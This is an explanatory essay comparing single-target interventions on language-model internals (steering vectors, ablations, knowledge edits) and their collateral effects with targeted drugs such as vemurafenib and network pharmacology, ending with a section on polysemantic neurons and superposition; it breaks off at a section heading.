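# Single-target and network-aware interventions on model internals, and their collateral effects

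## What is changed inside a model, and what counts as a collateral effect

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers who want different text usually train the model further or reword its instructions, but anyone with access to the model's internals can also change them directly. These internals are numbers. They include weights, which are set during training, and activations, which the model computes afresh for every input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains models by their internal workings, make such changes to learn what a part of the model does. The same changes can be used to control the model's behavior, but they may not have the intended effect, and they may also have unintended effects. Pharmacologists see both problems with drugs that target a single molecule.

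### The parts that researchers change

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Both blocks add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, of which there is one per token. Leaving out some rescaling, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives the update at each layer as

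h_new = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

where h is the stream as it enters the layer. Follow the sum back to the start, as another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), does, and the stream at any depth equals the representation of the input plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Later blocks all draw on this one stream. So a vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 is part of the input to layer 21, and its effects can travel through every layer after that. Nothing in the architecture reserves it for the behaviour that the researcher had in mind.

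The stream is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and a single one rarely means anything by itself. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the planned output that the model represents internally. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction φ in the space of activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this assumption, the dot product φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a positive multiple of φ to h strengthens it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others. Even when a direction turns a behaviour up or down, the model may also encode that behaviour elsewhere.

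Suppose a developer wants to make a model's answers more concise by changing its internals. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help to find a target. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The developer could search that dictionary for an entry that is active in long-winded passages, but the entry would only be a candidate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network may not use a feature even if the feature fits its description in words.

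An ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average. If the answers get shorter when the developer ablates one attention head, that head helped make them long.

A steering vector is a direction that the developer adds to the stream while the model runs. A common method is to subtract the average activation on wordy answers from the average on terse ones. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) describes a reasoning-length vector built from terse and verbose answers to the same prompts. The developer also chooses a strength, which sets how much of the vector to add.

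A knowledge edit is a small change to the weights, meant to alter one stored fact. An edit cannot make a model concise, because concision is not a fact, but it is the tool to use if the newly concise model keeps giving a firm's old address.

The concise model exists, more or less. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, shortened the output of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Much of that reasoning is re-checking, in paragraphs that open with words like "Wait" or "Let me verify". Vitenko took 35 points in one worked solution where such a paragraph was about to begin, and used an auxiliary pair of networks that translate activations into text and text back into activations. At each point Vitenko edited the text so that it predicted an ordinary next step in place of the doubt, translated both versions back, and averaged the differences into a single direction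 N of length 1. During generation, the steering rule at paragraph breaks is

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

with α = 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation itself. This is no gentle nudge. On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, output shrank by 45.8 per cent and accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points.

### Single-target and network-aware interventions

An intervention is single-target if its designer chooses and applies it based on its effect on one feature, direction, component or fact. It is network-aware if the design uses information about how the rest of the model will respond. The distinction doesn't depend on how many places the intervention changes. Direction N is added to the stream many times during a long answer, and even if it were also added at every layer, the intervention would still be single-target because it uses one direction chosen for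 one purpose. Ablating a single head is network-aware if the developer first works out which other heads share its function and which behaviours depend on it.

The line between single-target and network-aware interventions is not perfectly sharp. Vitenko considered only the re-checking when building N, but chose the strength that gave the largest saving while keeping the estimated accuracy loss within two points. That estimate gives a little information about the rest of the model, and most competent single-target work uses something similar.

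### Failing to work, and doing something else as well

Complaints about interventions often conflate two problems. The first is that the intended change does not happen or does not last. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for 67 behaviours using the standard method and kept those that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. They kept 52 on each of two Gemma models and 47 on a Qwen model, so between a fifth and a third of the vectors failed this test. An ablation can also fail when the contributions of other components change and the behaviour partly survives.

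Changing the target also doesn't guarantee the intended result. Vitenko compared N with a second direction, made by the averaging recipe, at equal strength on 150 questions. Both removed about 90 per cent of the re-checking paragraphs, but the median length of the reasoning fell by 55 per cent with N and by only 27 per cent with the other. In medicine, the drug dalcetrapib raised HDL ("good") cholesterol as intended. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of 15,871 patients in which those who took the drug had no fewer heart attacks and other cardiovascular events than those who did not.

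In the second case something else changes, which is a collateral effect. N works, and its effect lasts. In Vitenko's test of long answers, the re-checking was still almost entirely absent at the fiftieth paragraph. But accuracy fell by 3.05 points on MATH-500, a harder set, and by 7.0 points on competition problems. On those problems the model also switched into Chinese, without being asked to, in 37 per cent of its attempts.

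Increasing an intervention's strength may help if it does too little, but will often make its collateral effects worse. Collateral effects are not always harmful. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a larger Qwen model towards concision cut its word count by 28 per cent while accuracy rose from 81 to 88 per cent. I would be cautious about that gain because it may reflect only one more correct answer. The percentages match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 16, and a companion test in the same work used 16 prompts.

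### Off-target effects and on-target side effects

Pharmacologists classify unwanted effects by how the drug causes them. An off-target effect occurs when a drug acts on something other than its intended target. The allergy drug terfenadine blocked its intended target, a histamine receptor, but it also blocked hERG, a potassium channel in the heart. *Beyond Body Weight* recounts that the body normally broke the drug down before this mattered. In patients who also took certain antibiotics or antifungals, or drank grapefruit juice, it could build up enough to cause dangerous and sometimes fatal disturbances of heart rhythm. Terfenadine left the market in 1998.

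Cancer drugs such as cetuximab and erlotinib inhibit EGFR, a receptor that carries growth signals in tumour cells. Skin cells need the same receptor to renew themselves, so patients develop an acne-like rash. *Drug-induced adverse events in modern pharmacotherapy* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes much harm from targeted drugs as "on-target pharmacology expressed in the wrong tissue". A more selective EGFR inhibitor would not help, because blocking EGFR is what causes the rash. This is an on-target side effect, which occurs because the target has other uses.

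Researchers define "on-target" and "off-target" differently. Aronson and colleagues reserve "on-target" for an excess of the wanted effect, such as bleeding from the anticoagulant warfarin, and call all other adverse reactions off-target. Chen and colleagues themselves list the EGFR rash in a table of off-target toxicities. For models, the wider sense of "on-target" is more useful because it separates problems that more precise targeting could fix from those it could not.

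A concision vector might overlap with the direction for formal language, even though the two properties are unrelated. Adding it would then make answers stiffer as well as shorter, an off-target effect that a cleaner vector would remove. But the re-checking that makes answers long also catches errors, so suppressing it, however cleanly, should lose some right answers. At one of Vitenko's 35 points, for example, the model had computed an area as 624, then noted in the paragraph beginning "But" that the problem gives 288. The losses on MATH-500 fit this account, rising from zero at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest. They do not prove it, and Vitenko grants that the tests cannot separate lost checks from other effects of steering.

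Pharmacology offers a rough way to tell on-target from off-target effects. According to *Addressing Challenges in Targeted Therapy for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, on-target toxicity tends to occur across a whole class of drugs, while off-target toxicity is specific to one drug. For example, osimertinib and gefitinib both inhibit EGFR, but only osimertinib shows a certain toxicity to the heart. The equivalent test for a model is to pursue the same goal by different methods and see whether the side effect recurs. Vitenko did this on the competition problems with two other steering directions, a ban on words that introduce doubt, and a method that stops the reasoning early. Estimated accuracy fell under all of them, by 2.2 to 6.5 points on the small model, though the loss from early stopping could be chance. This suggests that the accuracy loss is on-target. It is harder to tell whether the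 switch to Chinese is. In one example the word ban, which adds no vector, also led the model to do its checking in Chinese, so a stray push towards Chinese cannot be the whole explanation.

### How to establish a collateral effect

A collateral effect is a difference from an unmodified baseline. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for each measure as the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score on the same prompts. Sampling noise can also produce a difference. Vitenko ran the unmodified model twice on the same 400 questions and got 90.2 and 91.4 per cent, a gap larger than the 0.82-point loss on GSM8K. Measuring a collateral effect therefore requires repeated samples and an interval around each difference. For the GSM8K loss, the interval runs from 0.21 to 1.42 points, which excludes zero.

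A plain instruction makes a good second baseline. Asking the model to solve problems concisely reduced token use on GSM8K by 34.9 per cent, with no clear change in accuracy. But prompts also have side effects. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, found that asking for a friendly reply made everyday conversation less professional in six of eight models. An unwanted change after steering may therefore come with the requested style, however that style is produced.

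Adding any vector of that size might have had the same effect. As a control, Vitenko added three vectors of the same magnitude as N, but in random directions, at the same places. On MATH-500 they made the output 5 to 8 per cent longer and left accuracy unchanged or slightly higher, so both the shortening and the loss of accuracy depend on the direction of N.

Random directions are not always harmless. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the measured share of "social" outputs by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at double the strength. Some larger Qwen models in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) drifted towards English under random pushes. The chosen directions had much larger effects in both studies, but those effects should be compared with the model's background sensitivity, which a single random draw measures poorly. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*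 (2026) uses a better control. For each of 72 failed cases, it compares a correction towards the activation of a successful run with eight random vectors of equal size and eight more at right angles to the correction. The correction rescued 51.4 per cent of the failures, the random vectors 2.8 per cent and the right-angled ones 1.6 per cent.

Even a well-made random control can show only that the direction matters, not whether the damage is off-target or on-target, because a random vector usually misses both the target and its neighbours.

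Finally, the researcher needs a list of things that should stay fixed, preferably written before the experiment. Yang and colleagues test fluency, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, refusal of harmful requests, social bias and truthfulness. Choosing such a list means deciding what the intervention was for. When Ong and colleagues steered a model towards minimal answers, its score for giving examples fell by 0.92 on a four-point scale. Measurement can't settle whether that drop is damage or just part of a short answer, so the developer has to say what "concise" includes. A list also can't reveal changes in anything it omits. Vitenko counts doubt paragraphs using English marker words, so a check written in Chinese would be miscounted as removed.

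Editing one fact in a model should sometimes change others. If a developer edits a model so that it places a firm's head office in Madrid instead of Paris, the model should also place the office in Spain. A test that requires the country to stay the same would score this good edit as a bad one. Such changes in other facts are called ripple effects, and an edit can go wrong by producing too few of them or too many. In this example, the firm's founder should stay the same.

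Medicine has faced most of these difficulties before. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the harm from targeted drugs to the way a disturbance spreads across connected pathways. This explanation may also apply to transformers, because their blocks all share one residual stream. Do single-target interventions on models fail, and cause collateral effects, for the same reasons as drugs aimed at one molecule, or is the resemblance superficial? And if a densely connected network is to blame in both cases, do interventions designed with the rest of the network in mind perform better in tests?

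## Why drugs aimed at one target fail

About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gathers 32 published studies of drug failure and reports a mean failure rate of 90.8 per cent for the 2010s. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* (Ovics, Regev and colleagues, 2020) summarises Harrison's count of 218 failures from 2013 to 2015, all between phase 2, when researchers test a drug on up to several hundred patients, and the application for approval. Companies gave a reason for 174 of these failures. Lack of efficacy accounted for 52 per cent of the 174, safety for 24 per cent, and strategic, commercial or operational reasons for the rest. In phase 3, the large trials that come last before approval, lack of efficacy accounted for 55 per cent and safety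 for only 14 per cent.

Filipova and colleagues reached a similar result more recently, though their data are hardly newer. Across 36 datasets that end in 2016, they attribute an average of 77 per cent of failures to biological causes, mainly efficacy and safety. Several of the researchers promote or develop alternatives to animal testing and present the failures as a reason to adopt them, but their figure is almost the same as Harrison's combined 76 per cent.

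These labels are too coarse to explain much. "Lack of efficacy" covers both drugs whose target was irrelevant to the disease and drugs whose target mattered but whose effect the cell cancelled out. "Safety" includes drugs that were safe only at doses too low to work. The totals also mix all kinds of drug candidates, so they cannot show whether aiming at a single target makes failure more likely.

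### Five reasons for failure

Sometimes the target does not drive the disease. Dalcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, which suggests that low HDL is more a sign of heart disease than a cause. A target can also matter in only some patients. The antibody cetuximab blocks EGFR, which passes its signal to a family of proteins called RAS. *Molecular Targets for the Treatment of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Cohen, Pudlarz and colleagues, 2020) reports that 40 to 50 per cent of colorectal cancers have a mutation in the RAS gene KRAS, and another 4 to 8 per cent in NRAS. The mutant protein stays active whether or not EGFR sends a signal, so blocking EGFR does not help these patients. Doctors now test for the mutations before they prescribe cetuximab.

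Drugs also bind molecules other than their target. Bepridil, an angina drug, blocks calcium channels. It also lengthened the QT interval, a measure of how long the heart's main chambers take to recover electrically after each beat, which could set off a dangerous rhythm. Bepridil lengthened the interval because it also blocks hERG, the potassium channel that terfenadine blocked. Blocking calcium channels should, if anything, shorten the interval, because it reduces a current that delays recovery. Ovics and colleagues recount that doctors first saw the problem in 1982, but the drug stayed on the market until 2004. Developers now screen candidates against panels of proteins to catch off-target effects early.

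A third problem is that the target may do other jobs in the body, as EGFR does in healthy skin. Vemurafenib is a less clear example. It inhibits BRAF, a protein that relays growth signals, and chemists designed it to prefer a mutant form found in many melanomas. In *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib* (Kopetz, Desai and colleagues, 2015), five of the 21 people with colorectal cancer who received the drug developed squamous-cell cancers of the skin. Healthy cells relay growth signals through normal BRAF and a close relative, CRAF. The usual explanation for the skin cancers is that vemurafenib can make BRAF and CRAF pair up and signal more strongly in cells where RAS is active. This side effect is on-target if the target is defined as BRAF in general, but off-target if it is defined as only the mutant form. The same ambiguity arises for features in a model.

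Vemurafenib also shows how close the effective dose can be to the harmful one. *Managing Side Effects of Vemurafenib Therapy for Advanced Melanoma* reports that researchers raised the dose in stages, saw severe fatigue, rash and joint pain at 1,120 mg twice a day, and settled on 960 mg, one-seventh less. Even at 960 mg, 11 of the 21 patients treated by Kopetz and colleagues had to interrupt treatment because of adverse events. Doctors have little room to lower the dose further, because melanomas seem to shrink only when the drug shuts down BRAF's signal almost completely.

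The last of the five reasons is that the rest of the cell may respond to a drug by restoring what the drug suppressed. This reason depends more than the others on the network around the target, and vemurafenib is again the best-studied case.

### Why vemurafenib fails in colorectal cancer

BRAF belongs to a chain of proteins called the MAPK pathway, in which each activates the next:

EGFR → RAS → BRAF or CRAF → MEK → ERK → growth

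The V600E mutation leaves BRAF permanently switched on, so ERK keeps driving growth without any upstream signal. It occurs in about half of melanomas and roughly a tenth of colorectal cancers. Since the mutation is the same in both, one might expect the same drug to work in both.

Vemurafenib works in melanoma, where the trial reported in *Improved survival with vemurafenib in melanoma with BRAF V600E mutation* (2011) compared it with chemotherapy in 675 patients. Tumours shrank substantially in 48 per cent of those on vemurafenib and 5 per cent of those on chemotherapy, according to Taieb, Lapeyre-Prost and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the best treatment options for BRAF-mutant metastatic colon cancer*. But only one of the 21 colorectal patients in the study by Kopetz and colleagues responded, and the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 2.1 months. With so few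 patients, the true response rate could be between 1 and 24 per cent, which is still well below the rate in melanoma. The drug reached similar concentrations in the blood of colorectal and melanoma patients, so poor absorption does not explain the difference.

Corcoran, Ebi and colleagues (2012), in *EGFR-mediated re-activation of MAPK signaling contributes to insensitivity*, followed the signal in cell lines from both cancers. In melanoma cells, vemurafenib kept the level of active ERK low. In colorectal cells the level fell and then, within 24 hours, climbed back to between 25 and 50 per cent of where it had started. Their account of the rebound runs as follows:

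1. Vemurafenib blocks mutant BRAF, and ERK activity drops.
2. ERK normally maintains the supply of Sprouty proteins, which stop receptors such as EGFR from activating RAS. With less active ERK, there is less Sprouty.
3. EGFR, which was active all along in these cells, can now activate RAS.
4. RAS activates CRAF, alone or paired with BRAF, and the signal reaches MEK and ERK by this other route.

The role of Sprouty is the least certain part. Corcoran and colleagues saw the level of one Sprouty protein fall as the signal returned, but they offer this only as a possible explanation. *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* (2012) reports that blocking BRAF makes EGFR itself more active, but Corcoran and colleagues found no clear increase over 48 hours. On their account, the drug instead removes something that was holding back the receptor's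 signal.

The evidence that the rebound depends on EGFR is stronger. *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* reports that melanoma cells, which normally have little EGFR, became resistant to vemurafenib when researchers made them produce it. Corcoran and colleagues ran the opposite test, blocking receptors in colorectal cells. MET and IGF1R were also unusually active in these cells, but ERK still recovered when drugs successfully blocked them. ERK stayed low with an EGFR inhibitor. In mice carrying human colorectal tumours, vemurafenib alone modestly slowed one of two tumour types and had no significant effect on the other. An EGFR inhibitor alone did no better, but the two drugs together shrank most of the tumours.

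The clinical data neither confirm nor refute this mechanism. Kopetz and colleagues found no link between the amount of EGFR in a tumour and its response, but with only one responder, their study could hardly have found one. They also took no biopsies during treatment to show whether ERK recovered. The tissue a tumour arises in clearly matters, though. *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reports that the drug shrank the tumours of 37 per cent of 62 patients whose lung cancers had mutations at the same position in BRAF.

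### Blocking BRAF and EGFR together

The laboratory results suggested combining a BRAF inhibitor with cetuximab. BEACON, a phase 3 trial, tested this in 665 people whose BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer had progressed after one or two earlier treatments. One group received cetuximab and encorafenib, a newer BRAF inhibitor. Another received these two drugs plus binimetinib, which blocks MEK. The control group received chemotherapy with cetuximab. Cohen and colleagues report median survival of 9.3 months in both experimental groups and 5.9 months in the control group. Tumours responded in 20 per cent of patients on two drugs, 26 per cent on three and 2 per cent on the control treatment.

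Taieb and colleagues note that EGFR antibodies alone had not helped heavily pre-treated patients with this mutation. BRAF inhibitors alone had not helped them either, so a developer who judged each drug on its own would have rejected both. However, BEACON had no group on encorafenib alone, so the improvement over a BRAF inhibitor by itself, from about one response in twenty to one in five, comes from comparing different trials. The MEK inhibitor, which blocks a further point in the same chain, added little, and median survival was the same without it.

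A median survival of 9.3 months is also far from a cure. *Effective MAPK Inhibition is critical for therapeutic responses in colorectal cancer* (Ahronian and Corcoran, 2015) reports that the first known mechanisms of resistance to such combinations all reactivated the MAPK pathway. Some tumours may contain resistant cells from the start. With a very sensitive test, Kopetz and colleagues found rare KRAS or NRAS mutations in nine of 16 tumours before treatment. When they treated mice carrying one patient's tumour, it shrank and then grew back with a KRAS mutation now common in it, because the few cells that already had the mutation had survived and multiplied.

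A later trial, BREAKWATER, tested the combination as a first treatment and added mFOLFOX6, a standard chemotherapy regimen. *Encorafenib, cetuximab, and mFOLFOX6 in BRAF-mutated colorectal cancer* (2025) reports median survival of 30.3 months, against 15.1 months for patients on chemotherapy with or without bevacizumab, a drug that restricts a tumour's blood supply. Serious adverse events were somewhat more common with the new treatment, at 46.1 against 38.9 per cent. Another group received encorafenib and cetuximab without chemotherapy. The organisers stopped enrolling patients in this group early, at 158, and The ASCO Post's *Encorafenib cetuximab plus chemotherapy improves survival* reports that its median survival was 19.5 months. Much of the gain therefore seems to depend on adding chemotherapy, the least selective part of the treatment.

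### Genetic support and well-connected targets

Individual drugs show that these failures happen, but not how often. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) covers 28,561 trials that stopped early. Organisers had entered their reasons as free text in a public registry, and the researchers trained a language model to sort them. Most stops had no direct connection to biology. The most common reason, at 37 per cent, was too few participants. The model assigned 2,197 trials to negative results, such as lack of efficacy, and 977 to safety or side effects.

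For each trial, the researchers checked whether genetic evidence linked the drug's target to the disease it was meant to treat. They expressed the result as an odds ratio:

OR = (supported ÷ unsupported, in trials stopped for a given reason) / (supported ÷ unsupported, in the comparison trials)

In trials stopped because of negative results, the odds that the target had genetic support were 39 per cent lower (an odds ratio of 0.61, where 1 means no difference). The ratio was 0.53 in cancer trials and 0.75 in others. It was 0.70 when the evidence came from mice that lacked the gene and developed a similar condition. One would expect this if many ineffective drugs had targets that do not drive the disease.

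Trials stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic are a useful control, because the pandemic should have nothing to do with the choice of target. These stops showed no association with genetic support. Stops for poor recruitment did show an association, though they should also be unrelated to the target. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suspect that organisers who cited recruitment had sometimes lost confidence in the drug as well. If so, the stated reasons for stopping trials only roughly match the real ones.

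The safety results are more directly relevant to networks, and they fit the idea that disturbing a target with many functions is dangerous. Trials were 1.5 times as likely to stop for safety when the target gene was highly constrained, meaning that people rarely carry damaged copies of it, presumably because the damage is harmful. The risk was 1.3 times as high when the gene was active in many tissues, and lower than expected (an odds ratio of 0.8) when its activity was concentrated in particular tissues. The risk was also higher for targets that physically interact with ten or more other proteins.

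These associations are weaker evidence than the efficacy result. The researchers tested many properties at the usual 5 per cent threshold without correcting for the number of tests. The link between negative results and weak genetic support would survive correction (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁸), but some of the safety findings might not. Cancer trials, which had about twice the odds of stopping for safety, also account for much of the safety pattern. If cancer drugs tend to be toxic and to target well-connected proteins, the number of partners could predict harm without causing it. Partner counts also depend partly on how much biologists have studied each protein, since they know more interactions for the ones they have studied most.

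### The case for hitting several targets

Network pharmacologists go further, concluding from cases like vemurafenib that selectivity itself can be a mistake. Hopkins's *Network pharmacology* (2008) describes the dominant approach as designing molecules that are as selective as possible for one target. It argues that living systems are robust to single disturbances, so very selective drugs may be less effective than drugs that act on several proteins, as many successful drugs do. Such drugs are harder to design, as Hopkins acknowledges, because the developer has to find the right combination of targets and then one molecule that affects all of them acceptably.

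Csermely, Ágoston and Pongor had similarly argued in *The efficiency of multi-target drugs* (2005) that a target may have a backup different enough that the same drug does not affect it. They cite aspirin-like painkillers, the diabetes drug metformin and the leukaemia drug Gleevec as successful drugs that act on many targets. One molecule is unlikely to bind several different proteins tightly, but they think weak binding may be enough, and possibly safer. Their example is memantine, an Alzheimer's drug that binds weakly and may have fewer side effects than tighter-binding drugs.

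*Structure and dynamics of molecular networks*, a later review by Csermely, Korcsmáros and colleagues (2013), reports that only 34 per cent of single-gene deletions in yeast slowed growth under ideal conditions. When researchers exposed the yeast to many different chemicals and environments, 97 per cent of deletions caused a defect in at least one of them. The yeast's robustness under ideal conditions supports the claim that single hits often do little, but the wider tests point to a risk of side effects, since a deletion that looks harmless in one setting usually does harm in another.

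The history of drug development does not show whether aiming at a single target makes drugs more likely to fail. According to the review, drug developers turned from physiological effects to molecular targets in the early 1980s. In the figures collected by Filipova and colleagues, the mean failure rate rose from 79.5 per cent in the 1980s to 90.8 per cent in the 2010s, but it was 89.7 per cent in the 1960s, before that turn. The early figures come mostly from small surveys, and regulation and the choice of diseases changed as well.

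The most direct evidence for the network argument comes from a simulation. Ágoston, Csermely and Pongor, in *Multiple, weak hits confuse complex systems*, used maps of gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli*, with 424 nodes and 521 links, and in yeast, with 689 nodes and 1,080 links. A link runs from a regulator to something it controls. They measured how well connected each network was by its network efficiency:

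NE = Σ 1/d(i, j), summed over all ordered pairs of different nodes

Here d(i, j) is the length of the shortest directed path from node i to node j, and a pair with no path contributes 0. In a chain A → B → C, the two direct links contribute 1 each and the path from A to C contributes ½, so NE is 2.5. Cutting the link from A to B reduces NE to 1, a loss of 60 per cent.

Deleting the most damaging node in *E. coli*, a regulator called crp with 72 links, lowered network efficiency by 15 per cent. Removing half the links of about four nodes did the same damage, as did weakening every link of five nodes. In yeast, about three nodes were enough with either method. The partly damaged nodes always included the most damaging one, so the alternative to deleting crp was to partly damage it and a few other nodes.

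Partial attacks on several nodes can affect more links in total, so Ágoston and colleagues also compared attacks that affected equal numbers of links, 72 in *E. coli* and 18 in yeast. The table gives the loss of network efficiency.

| Attack | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one node | 15% | 6% |
| Delete half the links of several nodes | 19.9% | 3.4% |
| Weaken all the links of several nodes | 7.4% | 3.0% |
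| Delete individual links anywhere | 26.9% | 14.0% |
| Weaken individual links anywhere | 16.9% | 7.6% |

This comparison is less favourable to multi-target drugs than the headline result. In the researchers' biochemical interpretation, a drug with low affinity weakens links, and a drug with low specificity affects all the links of a node. A weak multi-target drug would therefore correspond to the attack in the third row, which did only about half as much damage as deleting one node. The most effective attack deleted individual links all over the network, which would take several drugs that are both strong and highly specific.

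The score also measures damage rather than therapeutic benefit. That may be appropriate for an antibiotic, which is meant to destroy bacteria, but Csermely, Ágoston and Pongor acknowledge that drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure or psychosis need more specific models. In a patient, the same loss of efficiency could be a side effect. The 2013 review proposes attacking central nodes to kill infectious agents or cancer cells, but acting on the neighbours of those nodes in other diseases, where the aim is to change how cells behave.

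Random networks of the same size were even more vulnerable to multiple hits. Removing half the links of two nodes did as much damage as the worst single deletion, compared with about four nodes in *E. coli* and three in yeast. The advantage of spreading an attack therefore doesn't depend on how cells evolved, and real regulatory networks may be somewhat protected against it. The simulation also has no feedback, because its links change only when an attack changes them. In colorectal cancer, by contrast, vemurafenib fails because EGFR's signal gets through only after the drug has acted.

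### Where a single target is enough

Selective drugs can work very well when the target drives the disease and the cell cannot easily bypass it. Examples include vemurafenib in melanoma and pembrolizumab in some colorectal cancers. Pembrolizumab is an antibody against PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells. About one in twenty advanced colorectal cancers has a DNA repair fault that fills it with mutations and makes it easy for the immune system to recognise. Cohen and colleagues describe a phase 3 trial in such patients, in which pembrolizumab alone held the disease back for a median of 16.5 months, against 8.2 months with chemotherapy. After two years, 48 per cent of patients on pembrolizumab were alive without progression, compared with 19 per cent on chemotherapy. Most other colorectal cancers resist this kind of drug, so much of the success depends on choosing the right patients.

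The BRAF combination also depends on selectivity more than it may seem to. Encorafenib and cetuximab each have a well-defined target, and researchers paired them because experiments had identified how the signal came back. Blocking MET or IGF1R, which were also active in the same cells, did not keep ERK down, so the choice of second target mattered. A drug that weakly inhibited several growth receptors might have missed the one that restored the signal.

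Drug developers can use human genetics to choose targets. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite an analysis that found human genetic evidence supporting two-thirds of the drugs US regulators approved in 2021. Such evidence can help show whether a target matters to the disease, but it is less informative about how the cell will respond when a drug blocks it. For example, V600E is a well-established driver of colorectal cancer, but targeting it with vemurafenib alone failed as a treatment.

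## Polysemantic units and superposition

Bepridil harmed patients because it bound a potassium channel as well as its intended target. An intervention on a language model can similarly go off target when the unit a researcher changes carries several unrelated kinds of information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron (a single number inside a layer, usually in an MLP) that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Silencing this neuron to stop a model naming cities could also disturb how it handles dates and code.

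Such a neuron is polysemantic. One explanation for this property of individual neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must then overlap, and single neurons will respond to several features. Neurons can also be polysemantic when no feature directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores feature A in the direction (1, 1)/√2 and feature B in the direction (−1, 1)/√2. These directions are perpendicular, but both neurons respond to both features. When only A is present, at strength 1, each neuron has the value 0.71. Setting the first neuron to zero halves the readout of A and raises the readout of B from 0 to 0.5, although B is absent. Removing direction A instead reduces the readout of A to zero and leaves B unchanged. Working with directions instead of neurons avoids the side effect here, but it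 is not enough in superposition, because the directions themselves overlap.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on small networks with enough room to give every feature its own direction. Some neurons still became polysemantic, because the random starting weights happened to tie several features more strongly to the same neuron and training preserved that overlap.

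Human judgement is another problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators sets of sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of BERT, an early language model. The annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of these sets and in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing list of examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit means anything in particular. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from superposition.

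### The toy models

Researchers had speculated about superposition for some years before Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each synthetic feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighting some features more than others.

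With five features and two dimensions, the network keeps more features as they become sparser. If the features are always present, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

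Shi and colleagues use the smallest case to show why sharing can reduce error. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The positive part of h gives f₁, and the negative part gives f₂. Both readings are correct unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when neither is present. This happens with probability p² and makes both readings wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing f₁ alone and always reading f₂ as zero has an expected squared error of p. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

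*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses this trade-off as dividing a limited capacity among features. In its simplified model, the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important get nothing, and those in between can share dimensions if they are sparse enough. This suggests that rare features are more likely to share dimensions than common ones, so steering towards a rare topic might disturb more unrelated features than steering towards a common one.

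Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results would carry over to real networks, and the evidence since then is mostly indirect. In the early layers of the Pythia language models, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons that respond to both a particular compound word and unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations. A model that spread a feature over shared neurons would be expected to show this pattern, but a combination of finer features could also produce it.

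Liu and colleagues (2025) instead tested how loss (the error that training minimises) changes with model width. If the squared overlaps in a layer of m dimensions average 1/m, and overlap causes the model's errors, then loss should fall in proportion to 1/m. In open language models they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. However, they treated tokens as the features and examined only the final step that turns activations into word probabilities, so the result is little evidence about the intermediate layers where researchers usually steer.

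One direct test of superposition would be to list a layer's features, read each one back to a stated accuracy, and show that there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any trained network in their survey. Superposition is a reasonable working assumption about language models, but it has so far been proven only in toy models.

### How a push along one direction reaches other features

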